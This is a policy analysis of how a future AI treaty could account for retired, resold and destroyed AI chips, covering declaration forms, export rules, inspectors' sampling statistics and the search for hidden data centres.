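For newer chips, the best reply to the objection is supervised resale, in which a working chip changes owners but stays on the register. The draft treaty presumes approval for sales within and between member states, provided that the technical body tracks them and inspectors have the chance to observe the transfer. Resale lets the seller earn money from the chip instead of destroying it, and gives the buyer a cheaper chip.

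Supervised resale only postpones disposal, and it tends to move chips from a few large companies to many small owners. An inspector can visit ten big data centres far more easily than a thousand university machine rooms. Regulators could allow resale only to buyers who accept inspection, but that would lower the resale price.

The trade-off is easier for broken accelerators because an operator can destroy the processor without losing the other parts. Drilling through the die in front of an inspector permanently disables the processor but leaves the board, cooling parts and metals available for repair or recycling. The memory could still be used to build new accelerators, so the inspector should either see it destroyed too or record where it goes.

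## What owners of retired chips would have to declare

A chip register would soon be out of date if owners did not report what happened to the chips they retired. No treaty or law in force prescribes a form for such reports, so the one below is a suggestion. It adapts the form the IAEA offers states for declaring waste under Article 2.a.(viii) and adds fields for resale, because a new owner may use a retired chip again.

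### A model declaration

| Field | What the holder enters | On the IAEA's waste form? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Maker, model and memory size | Similar: waste type |
| Number of chips | A count for each status | Yes, but optional |
| Identity of each chip | Burned-in ID and printed serial number | No |
| Former holder | Name and register number | No |
| Present holder | Name and register number | No |
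| Previous place | Address | Yes |
| New place | Address, and the room if the chips are in storage | Yes, without the room |
| Status | Stored, failed, resold, stripped, destroyed or lost | Similar: conditioned form |
| Date | Day of the event, or the planned day | Only for planned processing |
| Next step | What the holder intends to do with the chips | Only for planned processing |
| Evidence | Test log, invoice, photographs or inspector's record | No |

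EU operators already report some of what the IAEA's form omits, such as receivers and dates. The IAEA's form can omit evidence because safeguards on the waste have already ended, but a chip declaration would be the reason for changing the account, so it would need supporting evidence.

If owners declared only how many chips they had destroyed, one could shred 100 nearly worthless V100s, report the destruction of 100 H100s and keep the H100s. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that links an ID burned into each chip to the chip's owner. A dead chip may be unable to report its ID electronically, so the owner should record which ID belongs to which printed serial number while the chip still works. This would also avoid Morgan Stanley's problem of two companies recording different serial numbers for the same drives.

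An owner who enters "failed" should also state whether tests have shown that the processor itself is dead, since a repair shop can often fix a fault elsewhere on the board. A chip would stay on the register until its owner entered "destroyed."

The form includes "lost" as an option mainly so that honest owners can report chips they cannot find. Morgan Stanley, for example, could not find 42 of the servers it had retired from its branches. An owner in that position might be tempted to write "destroyed" if the form had no way to report a loss.

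### An example batch

Suppose an imaginary company, Northfield Cloud, takes 1,000 H100s out of 125 servers in March 2027. It attaches a list of their IDs and serial numbers, gives its data centre as the previous place, and fills in the rest like this:

| Status | Chips | Present holder | New place | Date in 2027 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resold | 640 | Calder Compute | Calder's data centre | 9 March | Invoice and Calder's receipt list |
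| Stored | 200 | Northfield | Warehouse, room 4 | 3 March | Photographs of labels, seal numbers |
| Failed, cause unknown | 60 | Manufacturer | Repair centre | 12 March | Test logs, return numbers |
| Stripped, processor dead | 40 | Northfield | Repair workshop | 15 March | Test logs, parts list |
| Destroyed | 60 | None | Elimination facility | 6 April | Inspector's record, photographs of each die |

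The register would then list 640 of the chips under Calder, 60 under the manufacturer and 240 under Northfield. Only the other 60 would have been removed from it, although Northfield's accountants might have written off all 1,000.

The 40 stripped chips stay on the register even though they will never run again, because Northfield still has their processors. If they were removed, Northfield could later present the dead processors to an inspector under the labels of working chips. Northfield should enter "destruction" as the next step for these chips and give a planned date.

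### Who reports

States collect information from operators and declare it to the IAEA. A chip agreement could work the same way, with each holder filing with a national authority. But a state that wanted to divert chips could alter the reports before passing them on, so inspectors would also need to see the holders' original forms.

Each party to a disposal knows only part of what happened. The owner knows which chips it had, a broker knows who bought them, and a recycler knows what arrived at the shredder.

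Shavit suggests that the most recent holder of wafers and dies on their way from the factory should be responsible for any that go missing. If the same rule applied to retired chips, Northfield would be responsible for a chip until someone else confirmed receiving it. A broker who stored chips in its own warehouse would have to report as a holder, but one who only introduced the buyer to the seller would not. Sellers who disliked depending on a buyer's paperwork could make the confirmation a condition of the sale.

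### Before or after the event

A yearly report of moves, as in the nuclear rules, would be too slow for chips, which smugglers can move abroad within weeks. These deadlines would probably work better:

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, storage or stripping | Holder | Monthly list |
| Sale, or return to the maker | Sender | Before dispatch |
| Arrival | Receiver | Within 10 days |
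| Destruction | Holder | 30 days before |
| Destruction | Facility | The same day |
| Loss or theft | Holder | Within 3 days of discovery |

Destruction needs advance notice because an inspector who learns of it afterwards may find only fragments. Northfield would have to give notice by 7 March to destroy its 60 chips on 6 April. Thirty days should be enough, since inspectors only have to decide whether to attend. An owner could keep using a working chip until the last day. The nuclear rules allow 180 days partly so that waste can be put back under safeguards, which a chip awaiting destruction doesn't need because it has never left the account.

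Owners cannot give advance notice of a chip failure. An owner with a million chips would report about 830 failures a month at a failure rate of 1% a year, or 7,500 at 9%. A monthly list could cover either number. If owners had to file a separate form for each failure, most of the forms would be late.

### Matching the seller's and buyer's reports

If both sides had to report a sale, there would be two independent records of it. The seller, Northfield, would file its list of 640 chips before shipping them, and the register would mark them as in transit. The buyer, Calder, would then read the IDs from the chips it received and file its own list. Once the lists matched, the register would move the chips to Calder's account.

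Suppose Calder lists only 628 chips. Of these, 625 are on Northfield's list and three are not, so 15 of Northfield's chips are missing from Calder's list. If the three unmatched IDs are copying errors, 12 chips still need an explanation. If the IDs are genuine but the register has never listed them, someone has been holding unregistered chips.

Calder, the buyer, should file its list before seeing the one from Northfield, the seller, so that it has to read the chips' IDs and can't copy Northfield's figures. The EU's rules for waste shipments lack this safeguard, since the receiver may copy the sender's figures.

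The same procedure would help account for scrapped chips, because the recycler would file a receipt for every chip that arrived. These receipts would be especially useful for chips that cloud companies design for themselves, since those chips may never have a buyer to report them.

Matching the seller's and buyer's declarations cannot detect fraud if both agree to lie. A shell company could confirm receipt of 640 chips and close the next month. The register would still record the last holder and the date, but inspectors would have to visit new buyers soon after delivery.

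### Exports

For each export, the buyer would have to provide a receipt and both states would have to record the transfer. The exporting state should keep the chips on its account until the importing state confirms their arrival. Otherwise the two national totals could differ for months with no one responsible for the gap, much as Malaysian and Chinese customs figures for server shipments differ now.

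Owners could easily evade these rules by exporting chips as scrap if the shipping papers give only a weight. A simple remedy would be to ban the export of chips as scrap unless their processor dies have been destroyed. Owners could still export broken but intact chips for repair, and would declare them like any other transfer. Customs officers inspecting a container of scrap circuit boards would then only have to check the dies for holes.

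Sales to states outside the agreement are harder to account for, because nobody there has to confirm anything. The draft treaty on superintelligence would ban these sales, partly so that access to chips gives states a reason to join. An agreement that allowed them should probably count every chip sold this way as in undeclared use, since inspectors would have no right to look for it.

### Small holders

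Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-centre chips if they hold only a small fraction of the total. That seems sensible for a student with one old accelerator, but the limit needs to be set carefully.

If holders at or below the draft treaty's monitoring limit of 16 H100s were exempt from all reporting, Northfield could sell its 640 chips to 40 companies with the same owner, 16 chips to each. Even if every small holder were honest, 10,000 of them with 16 H100s each would together have 160,000, equivalent to about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025.

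A better exemption would excuse small holders from routine reports on chips they keep, but still require a report when chips change hands. The seller would record who bought them, and the recycler would record them when they arrived as scrap. Companies with the same owner would count as one holder. The exemption limit should also be set in computing power rather than number of chips, because a V100 does far less work than an H100.

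### What existing proposals require

Shavit's directory is part of a plan to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. Inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of a company's chips, so they would need to know which chips the company has.

Entries in the chip directory would start at the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the manufacturing level used for efficient AI chips, and suggests that an international group of governments monitor them. The directory would record each chip's first owner and would be updated whenever a chip was resold or damaged. Shavit does not specify who would report these changes, how soon, or what evidence of damage would be required.

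Random sampling would catch an owner who had sold a listed chip without reporting it, because the owner could not produce the chip. It would miss an owner who had falsely reported the chip destroyed, because the chip would no longer be on the list that inspectors sample from.

To guard against false reports, Shavit proposes investigating any owner who loses many chips or has many "destroyed beyond recognition". Shavit describes such destruction as rare, but an industrial shredder does this to every batch. Investigations would therefore take a great deal of time unless a rule excluded witnessed destruction. There is also no set number of lost chips that would trigger an investigation. A fixed percentage would favour large owners, since a 1% threshold would let an owner of a million chips lose up to 10,000 without being investigated.

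By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit doubts that governments could find or upgrade all of them. Declarations at retirement might help governments find more of them. A recycler that had to report every accelerator it received would report unregistered chips too, though only when they were nearly worthless.

Before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, evaluated a national US register of high-end AI chips. Makers would register the chips, and holders would report each transfer to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Registration would be fairly easy to enforce, because two or three American companies sell nearly all such chips. But shredding a chip would not be a transfer, so under those two duties a shredded chip would stay on the register indefinitely under its last owner's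 name.

Reporting transfers abroad would be the hardest part. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the United States making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The United States could extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that did not comply. The group expected allies to object to American overreach and surveillance, and thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need more funding to run the scheme.

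The draft treaty is much stricter about retirement, because a chip stays on the account until the technical body certifies its destruction, even if the owner reports that it has failed. The technical body would have to decide what evidence is enough to certify destruction, and for a large batch that decision would matter more than how any form is laid out.

The treaty is more lenient on sales of chips than on sales of the machines that make them, on the grounds that a chip typically lasts only a few years while a factory can make chips for many. That reasoning is weaker if eight-year-old V100s can still train models. It would be safer to assume that chips sold under the treaty will need tracking for a decade.

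### US export rules in December 2026

Export rules are the closest existing equivalent to a duty to declare used chips. They still apply after a chip's first sale because they also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within some countries. US law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user.

The newest rule makes this important for resale. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a measure against remote use of American chips through foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November. A Malaysian cloud company now generally needs a US licence to sell its old H100s to another Malaysian company.

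No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and meets certain conditions, but whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. The report is effectively a seller's declaration, although it covers only the buyers who probably pose the least risk.

The rules for disposal abroad are less clear. A foreign owner that gives working chips to a local recycler has changed their end user, so in those five countries it would probably need a licence. If it shreds them on its own premises, it hasn't transferred them to anyone and probably wouldn't need one. An owner that can't get a licence to sell therefore has a reason to scrap working chips, or to claim it scrapped them and sell them secretly.

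Inside the United States, these rules do not require an owner to report the domestic sale or scrapping of a chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

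Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed this plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that negotiators might release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not as of 5 December.

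The final wording could differ from earlier drafts. The most detailed recent draft is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga drafted in June for the House defence bill. The wording has changed noticeably since the *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025). The table relies on *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) for the March version and the original deadlines.

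| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What counts as a security mechanism | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | Adds audits as an example | Audits, company attestations, location pings or other proof |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year, and optional |

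The June amendment would apply when a chip moves to or within a foreign country, including through resale. A foreign owner who sold an old A100 to a neighbour might have to enter it in a tracking system for the first time. Huizenga's text would bar the Commerce Department from requiring physical changes to the hardware for location checks, so old chips would need software or an audit instead.

The amendment mentions retirement in only one place. A company can meet the requirement by regularly attesting that all its chips are accounted for, but only if it certifies that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. Only US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and others the Commerce Department considers reliable could use this option. The text does not define disposal or require companies to list the chips they dispose of.

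The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It could demand information for this record from anyone involved in selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Recyclers are not named, although a court might decide that some of them count as sellers. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty. This is a good argument, because starting the record later would mean having to work out where the chips already exported had gone.

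Location pings increase the need for disposal records. In a ping, a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A shredded chip, a spare on a warehouse shelf and a smuggled chip that someone has switched off would all fail to respond. Without declarations of storage and destruction, the department could not tell these cases apart.

The amendment could provide much of the data for a register of exported chips. It would not apply to chips in the United States, which has a large share of the world's stock, so an international agreement would need another law to cover American owners.

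### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, replied that NVIDIA's representatives had agreed privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

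NVIDIA's later actions support Foster. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement. The software verifies a chip's location and identity, and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, well under 1% of the chips sold so far.

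Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSET that the software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. This is accurate enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Beijing. But the software might not reliably tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, because Singapore is only about 30 miles across and lies next to the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It could not confirm that Northfield's 200 spares were in room 4, even if they were switched on.

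The companies that would do the paperwork worry about cost. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November export rule added time-consuming checks for honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". Rudometkin also said the company would adopt NVIDIA's tool if that helped its customers get approval. Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to study costs and allow the department to waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

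A retirement declaration should cost much less than continuous tracking. If a worker took one minute to scan and record each chip, at $50 an hour, declaring a million chips would cost about $830,000, or 83 cents a chip. That is trivial for a used H100 worth $18,500 and tolerable for a V100 worth $60. Investigating mismatches would probably cost more than the scanning.

Chip makers also fear that tracking would reduce their foreign sales. Some of the bill's supporters expect the opposite. The 2025 text argues that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. According to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report, three American security companies that develop location technology made the same argument to Congress and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Other supporters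 consider the security benefit worth the lost sales. When the House committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

Customers may also distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company, particularly if they suspect that Washington could switch it off. Huizenga's amendment would bar the Commerce Department from using it to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or anything that meaningfully weakened a chip's cybersecurity. The department would also have to prioritize confidentiality when developing stricter requirements, and explain how its rules would work in countries with their own privacy laws. These protections may not satisfy a foreign government, since a later Congress could change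 them.

A declaration form avoids the kill-switch problem because it adds nothing to the chip, but it still reveals sensitive information. A competitor could learn from Northfield's form how fast the company was upgrading and who bought its old chips, and an army would not want an adversary to know where it stored its spares.

Owners could limit what they disclose by adapting a method that Shavit proposes for training records. The owner would give inspectors a hash of each entry, a short code that conceals the entry but no longer matches if anyone changes it. Inspectors would then ask to see the full entry only for the chips they chose to check. Serial numbers are easy to guess, so the owner would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise anyone with the hashes could try likely entries until one matched. Matching sales would need an extra step, because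 the seller's and buyer's hashes would differ even when their lists agreed. A national authority that both companies trusted could compare the full lists and report only the mismatches to inspectors, who would then have to trust that authority or check a sample of its work.

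## How an inspector would balance the account and test it

An inspector could check a chip register with the same material balance that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. The method's weak point is false scrapping, which removes the same chips from both the records and the stock, so the two still match.

### One year in an invented state

Velmark is an invented state, and its figures are illustrative. Chip owners there start the year with 1,000,000 declared chips and add 400,000. They retire 120,000, selling 60,000 to buyers inside Velmark, reporting 40,000 as destroyed and storing 20,000.

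Sold and stored chips stay on the register, so only the 40,000 destroyed chips come off the national total.

| Account | Opening stock | Additions | Removals | Book stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original owners, chips in use | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 120,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Buyers of used chips | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Storage | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| All of Velmark | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 1,360,000 |

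An inspector who subtracted all 120,000 retired chips would expect to find only 1,280,000 and would fail to account for 80,000 that may still work. If the buyers were abroad, Velmark's total would be 1,300,000, and other states would have to add the 60,000 sold chips to their own accounts.

Now suppose that 13,000 chips pass into undeclared use through the three drains. Owners falsely report 4,000 as destroyed, sell 3,000 without telling the register, and sell 6,000 to a company that then disappears with them. A count of every chip at every declared address would give these results:

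| Account | Book stock | Chips found | Gap | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original owners, chips in use | 1,280,000 | 1,277,000 | 3,000 | Unreported sale |
| Buyers of used chips | 60,000 | 54,000 | 6,000 | Vanished buyer |
| Storage | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | – |
| All of Velmark | 1,360,000 | 1,351,000 | 9,000 | – |

The 4,000 chips falsely reported as scrapped appear nowhere in the table. An inspector could find them only by comparing the owners' claim of 40,000 scrapped chips with the elimination facility's receipts, which should show only 36,000 arrivals. The IAEA calls this kind of mismatch a shipper/receiver difference and tracks it separately from material unaccounted for.

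Chips that Velmark never declared would be missing from the table too, so if it had hidden 50,000 chips before the first declaration, its books could still balance perfectly every year. Shavit points out that chips sold before tracking began set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors can reliably detect.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not need to count every chip each year, because a random sample can reveal whether many entries are false. If a share *f* of the entries is false, a single random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a chance *P* of finding at least one false entry, the inspector needs

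n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is rounded up. For P = 95% and f = 10%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, so 29 checks are enough. If one entry in a hundred is false, the inspector needs 299. The table also includes the IAEA's usual detection targets of 20%, 50% and 90%.

| False entries | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
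| 1 in 10 | 3 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 224 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The size of the stock does not appear in the formula, so 299 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 20,000. But an agreement would probably set its limit as a number of missing chips, and 1% of a million is 10,000. The IAEA's own formula starts from the amount that matters:

n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D))

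N is the number of items, and D is the smallest number of false ones that would give a diverter the amount inspectors are concerned about. Inspectors would have to check about 3,830 of the owners' 1,280,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. They would have to check about 219,000 to have the same chance of noticing that 16 were missing, which is the draft treaty's monitoring limit if the chips are H100s. At 30 seconds a chip, that would take about 230 inspector-days, which is feasible but too long for a quick sample.

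Inspectors should also sample each account separately. The 6,000 chips missing from the buyers' account are a tenth of that account, so 29 checks there would probably detect the loss. The same chips are only 0.44% of the national register, so inspectors sampling the whole register would need 678 checks for the same chance of detecting it. Inspectors have to choose the chips at random across all the buyers, because they would learn nothing about the other buyers by checking 29 chips in one honest buyer's warehouse.

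A small sample can detect a loss without measuring it well. If 3 of 29 sampled chips were missing, the true number missing from the buyers' account could be from about 1,300 to 16,000. When the IAEA finds a false item, it plans a follow-up sample. In Velmark, inspectors could instead count all 60,000 resold chips, which would take about 63 inspector-days.

The formulas assume that an inspector who picks a false item will recognise it. The IAEA treats recognition as a separate probability, which would matter for chips because smugglers have allegedly used replica servers with copied labels. If a check exposed only half of the replicas, inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a false entry when one in a hundred is false. Running a short test on each chip would probably be cheaper than doubling the sample.

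An owner could also borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA lists borrowing among the ways to conceal a diversion. To counter this, the agency can inspect several plants at once, or arrive at short notice on a random date after operators have filed their latest figures in a secure electronic mailbox. The same methods should work for chips, and borrowing would be harder because each borrowed chip would report the wrong ID.

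### Why shredded chips need an earlier check

Random checks work for stored and resold chips because each chip should be where the register lists it. They are less useful for destroyed chips, which even an honest owner cannot produce. An inspector who sampled 299 of the 40,000 destruction records would learn only whether the paperwork was in order.

The IAEA's statisticians consider how long evidence of an event remains detectable. Inspectors may be unable to identify a shredded chip, so they have to draw their sample from the owners' advance notices, while the chips are still whole. If a tenth of the 40,000 were dead chips with false labels, 29 identity checks would probably find at least one, provided inspectors could recognise the fakes.

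Inspectors would then have to make sure the chips they had sampled were the ones shredded. They could seal the containers after the check and watch staff open them, or attend some of the shredding unannounced. Suppose the facility destroys the 40,000 chips in 80 batches of 500, and eight are shams. Inspectors who attended 25 batches at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one sham. But if the owner knew the dates in advance, it could schedule all eight shams for other days.

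Destroyed chips would be easier to check if owners drilled through each die instead of shredding it. If owners kept the pieces for a year, inspectors could sample them as they do stored chips. The identifying marks would have to survive the drilling, and owners would need somewhere to keep the pieces.

### An inflated failure rate

An owner can also hide a diversion among genuine failures. Suppose Velmark's owners run a million chips and 4% of them, or 40,000, fail in a year. The owners report 5%, or 50,000, and divert the extra 10,000 working chips.

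Chance could not explain the difference. If failures were independent, the yearly number would vary around 40,000 with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 200. An excess of 10,000 is about 50 times that. Real failures are not independent, because one cooling fault can damage a whole rack, but even if chips always failed in groups of 100, the standard deviation would be only about 2,000.

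But the inspector doesn't know that the true failure rate is 4%. Measured rates range from less than 1% a year to several percent a month, depending on the model, the workload and the cooling. An underwater experiment suggests that the surroundings matter a lot. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a sealed capsule of 864 servers that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people who might knock a cable loose. The capsule held no GPUs, so accelerators might not benefit as much. But if an owner achieved the same improvement and still reported the usual 4%, it could divert 35,000 chips a year.

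Suppose the inspector's estimate of the true failure rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On a million chips that is 5,000 failures, so an excess of 10,000 is two standard deviations. An alarm set at two standard deviations would catch the owner about half the time. If the standard deviation were one percentage point, an alarm set at two standard deviations would catch the owner about one time in six.

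Inspecting the failed chips is much more effective. Of the 50,000 chips reported as failed, 10,000 (one in five) would be missing because they are working somewhere else, so a random sample of 14 would have a 95% chance of including a missing one. To pass the inspection, the owner would have to find 10,000 dead chips to replace them and copy the right ID onto each. This test works only if owners must keep failed chips until inspectors have had a chance to see them. For chips returned under warranty, inspectors could compare the owner's list with the manufacturer's receipts. Failure rates would then be useful mainly for choosing which owners to visit.

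### Small losses over five years

If the owners filed the same false reports for five years, 50,000 chips would disappear. The IAEA adds up unexplained differences over several periods to look for trends. Doing the same for chips would make chance matter less, but it would not help with an uncertain failure rate. Over five years, the standard deviation due to chance grows only from about 200 chips to about 440. An inspector whose estimate of the failure rate is half a percentage point too high will excuse 5,000 extra failures every year, or 25,000 in total. The excess of 50,000 is therefore still only two standard deviations after five years.

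Whether 50,000 chips is a lot depends on the aim of the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, and that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the missing chips were H100s, they would have about a fifteenth of that data centre's computing power and half that of Colossus 1, the largest in September 2024. Some would be five years old by the end, making them less competitive but not harmless.

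Under an agreement that banned training above a fixed size, 50,000 H100s would be an enormous breach. They could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours, on the same assumptions by which 16 H100s would take two years. Real training would be slower because so many chips lose time exchanging data, but the delay would matter little to the owner.

### What to do about a gap

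Most gaps in a large register would probably have innocent causes, so it makes sense to begin with the cheapest explanations. Suppose that the count in Velmark falls 11,000 short. Of these, 9,000 really are in undeclared use, and the other 2,000 are at repair shops or listed under the wrong number. The response could go like this:

| Step | What inspectors do | Chips explained or found | Still missing |
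|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct the records | Look for copying errors, late reports and chips away for repair | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 2. Trace the buyers | Follow invoices, payments and delivery papers | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| 3. Inspect | Visit the addresses that the papers lead to | 500 | 5,000 |
| 4. Investigate | Question staff and ask other states for records | – | 5,000 at the start |

Checking for typing errors first gives a smuggler more time, so each step should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks for checking the records and a month for checking the buyers. If a buyer's office is empty, inspectors should go straight to an investigation. They could also bar the owner from selling or scrapping more of the same chips until the gap is resolved.

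A dishonest owner might use the first step to falsify its records. The IAEA requires every correction to identify the entry it replaces, so inspectors can see what the operator originally reported. A chip register should keep old entries for the same reason.

The IAEA follows a similar sequence. It calls a conflict between records, or between the records and what inspectors see, a *discrepancy*, and first looks for an innocent explanation. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, the IAEA may conclude that declared material is missing. A significant difference in a material balance counts as a possible *anomaly*, meaning that it might result from diversion. Refusing inspectors access they are entitled to, or tampering with their equipment, also counts as a possible anomaly. The state must send a special report if it loses more than an agreed amount of material, and the IAEA can seek a special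 inspection to check that report.

When the IAEA tests whether measurement error explains a difference, it typically sets the test so that only about 1% of honest accounts trigger a false alarm. Chip inspectors would have no such allowance for measurement error, and even one clerical error per 10,000 entries would leave 136 chips in Velmark to explain. An agreement would need to let inspectors close small cases without an explanation. The unexplained chips should stay on the owner's record, so that an owner who lost 50 every year would eventually attract attention.

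### Looking for undeclared data centres

Inspectors who missed chips leaving the register might still find them once someone put them back into use, because large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in its methodology as the features that distinguish these sites.

These clues weaken quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to conceal them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find.

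| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Their main evidence is a program that classifies satellite images. In its test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 50,000 chips lost in Velmark.

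The power supply might reveal such a site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 50,000 would need about 65 MW. They suggest monitoring power grids and off-grid generation, but note that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might generate the power secretly. A steady load is also weak evidence by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines.

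A state could try to hide the chips at sea. Teague and colleagues considered an underwater cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s and found that power and cooling would be manageable. Repairs would be a severe obstacle, since staff have to reseat connectors and clean optical parts by hand. Once the cluster was running, its heat would probably go unnoticed except in shallow, calm water, and its sound would be hard to attribute. An inspector would have the best chance of detecting it during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and their transponders make them trackable. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

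The easiest place to hide chips may be inside a declared data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware at the largest site it tracked in November, in New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 MW. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. An extra 65 MW would be only 6% of the site's power, far too little to notice from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest checking buildings against their declared plans, as the IAEA does, which could reveal a hidden room. They also recommend requesting suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

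*Largest AI Data Center* estimates that Epoch AI's public dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power at the end of March 2026. The dataset probably includes most of the largest sites, but Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI has published its methodology but not the details of how to analyse the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its tracking model only to companies. An international inspectorate would therefore probably have to train its own analysts.

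Satellites would therefore make up for weak retirement records only if the missing chips ended up together, because satellite detection can limit the size of a single hidden site but not the total number of hidden chips. A diverter could spread 50,000 H100s over ten sites of 5,000, each drawing around 6 MW and too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become more practical as developers learn to train models over slower connections between sites.

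Inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden sites throughout an agreement, because chips falsely reported as scrapped could supply those sites every year. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search only when the agreement begins. That would be true only if tracked chips could not be diverted later.

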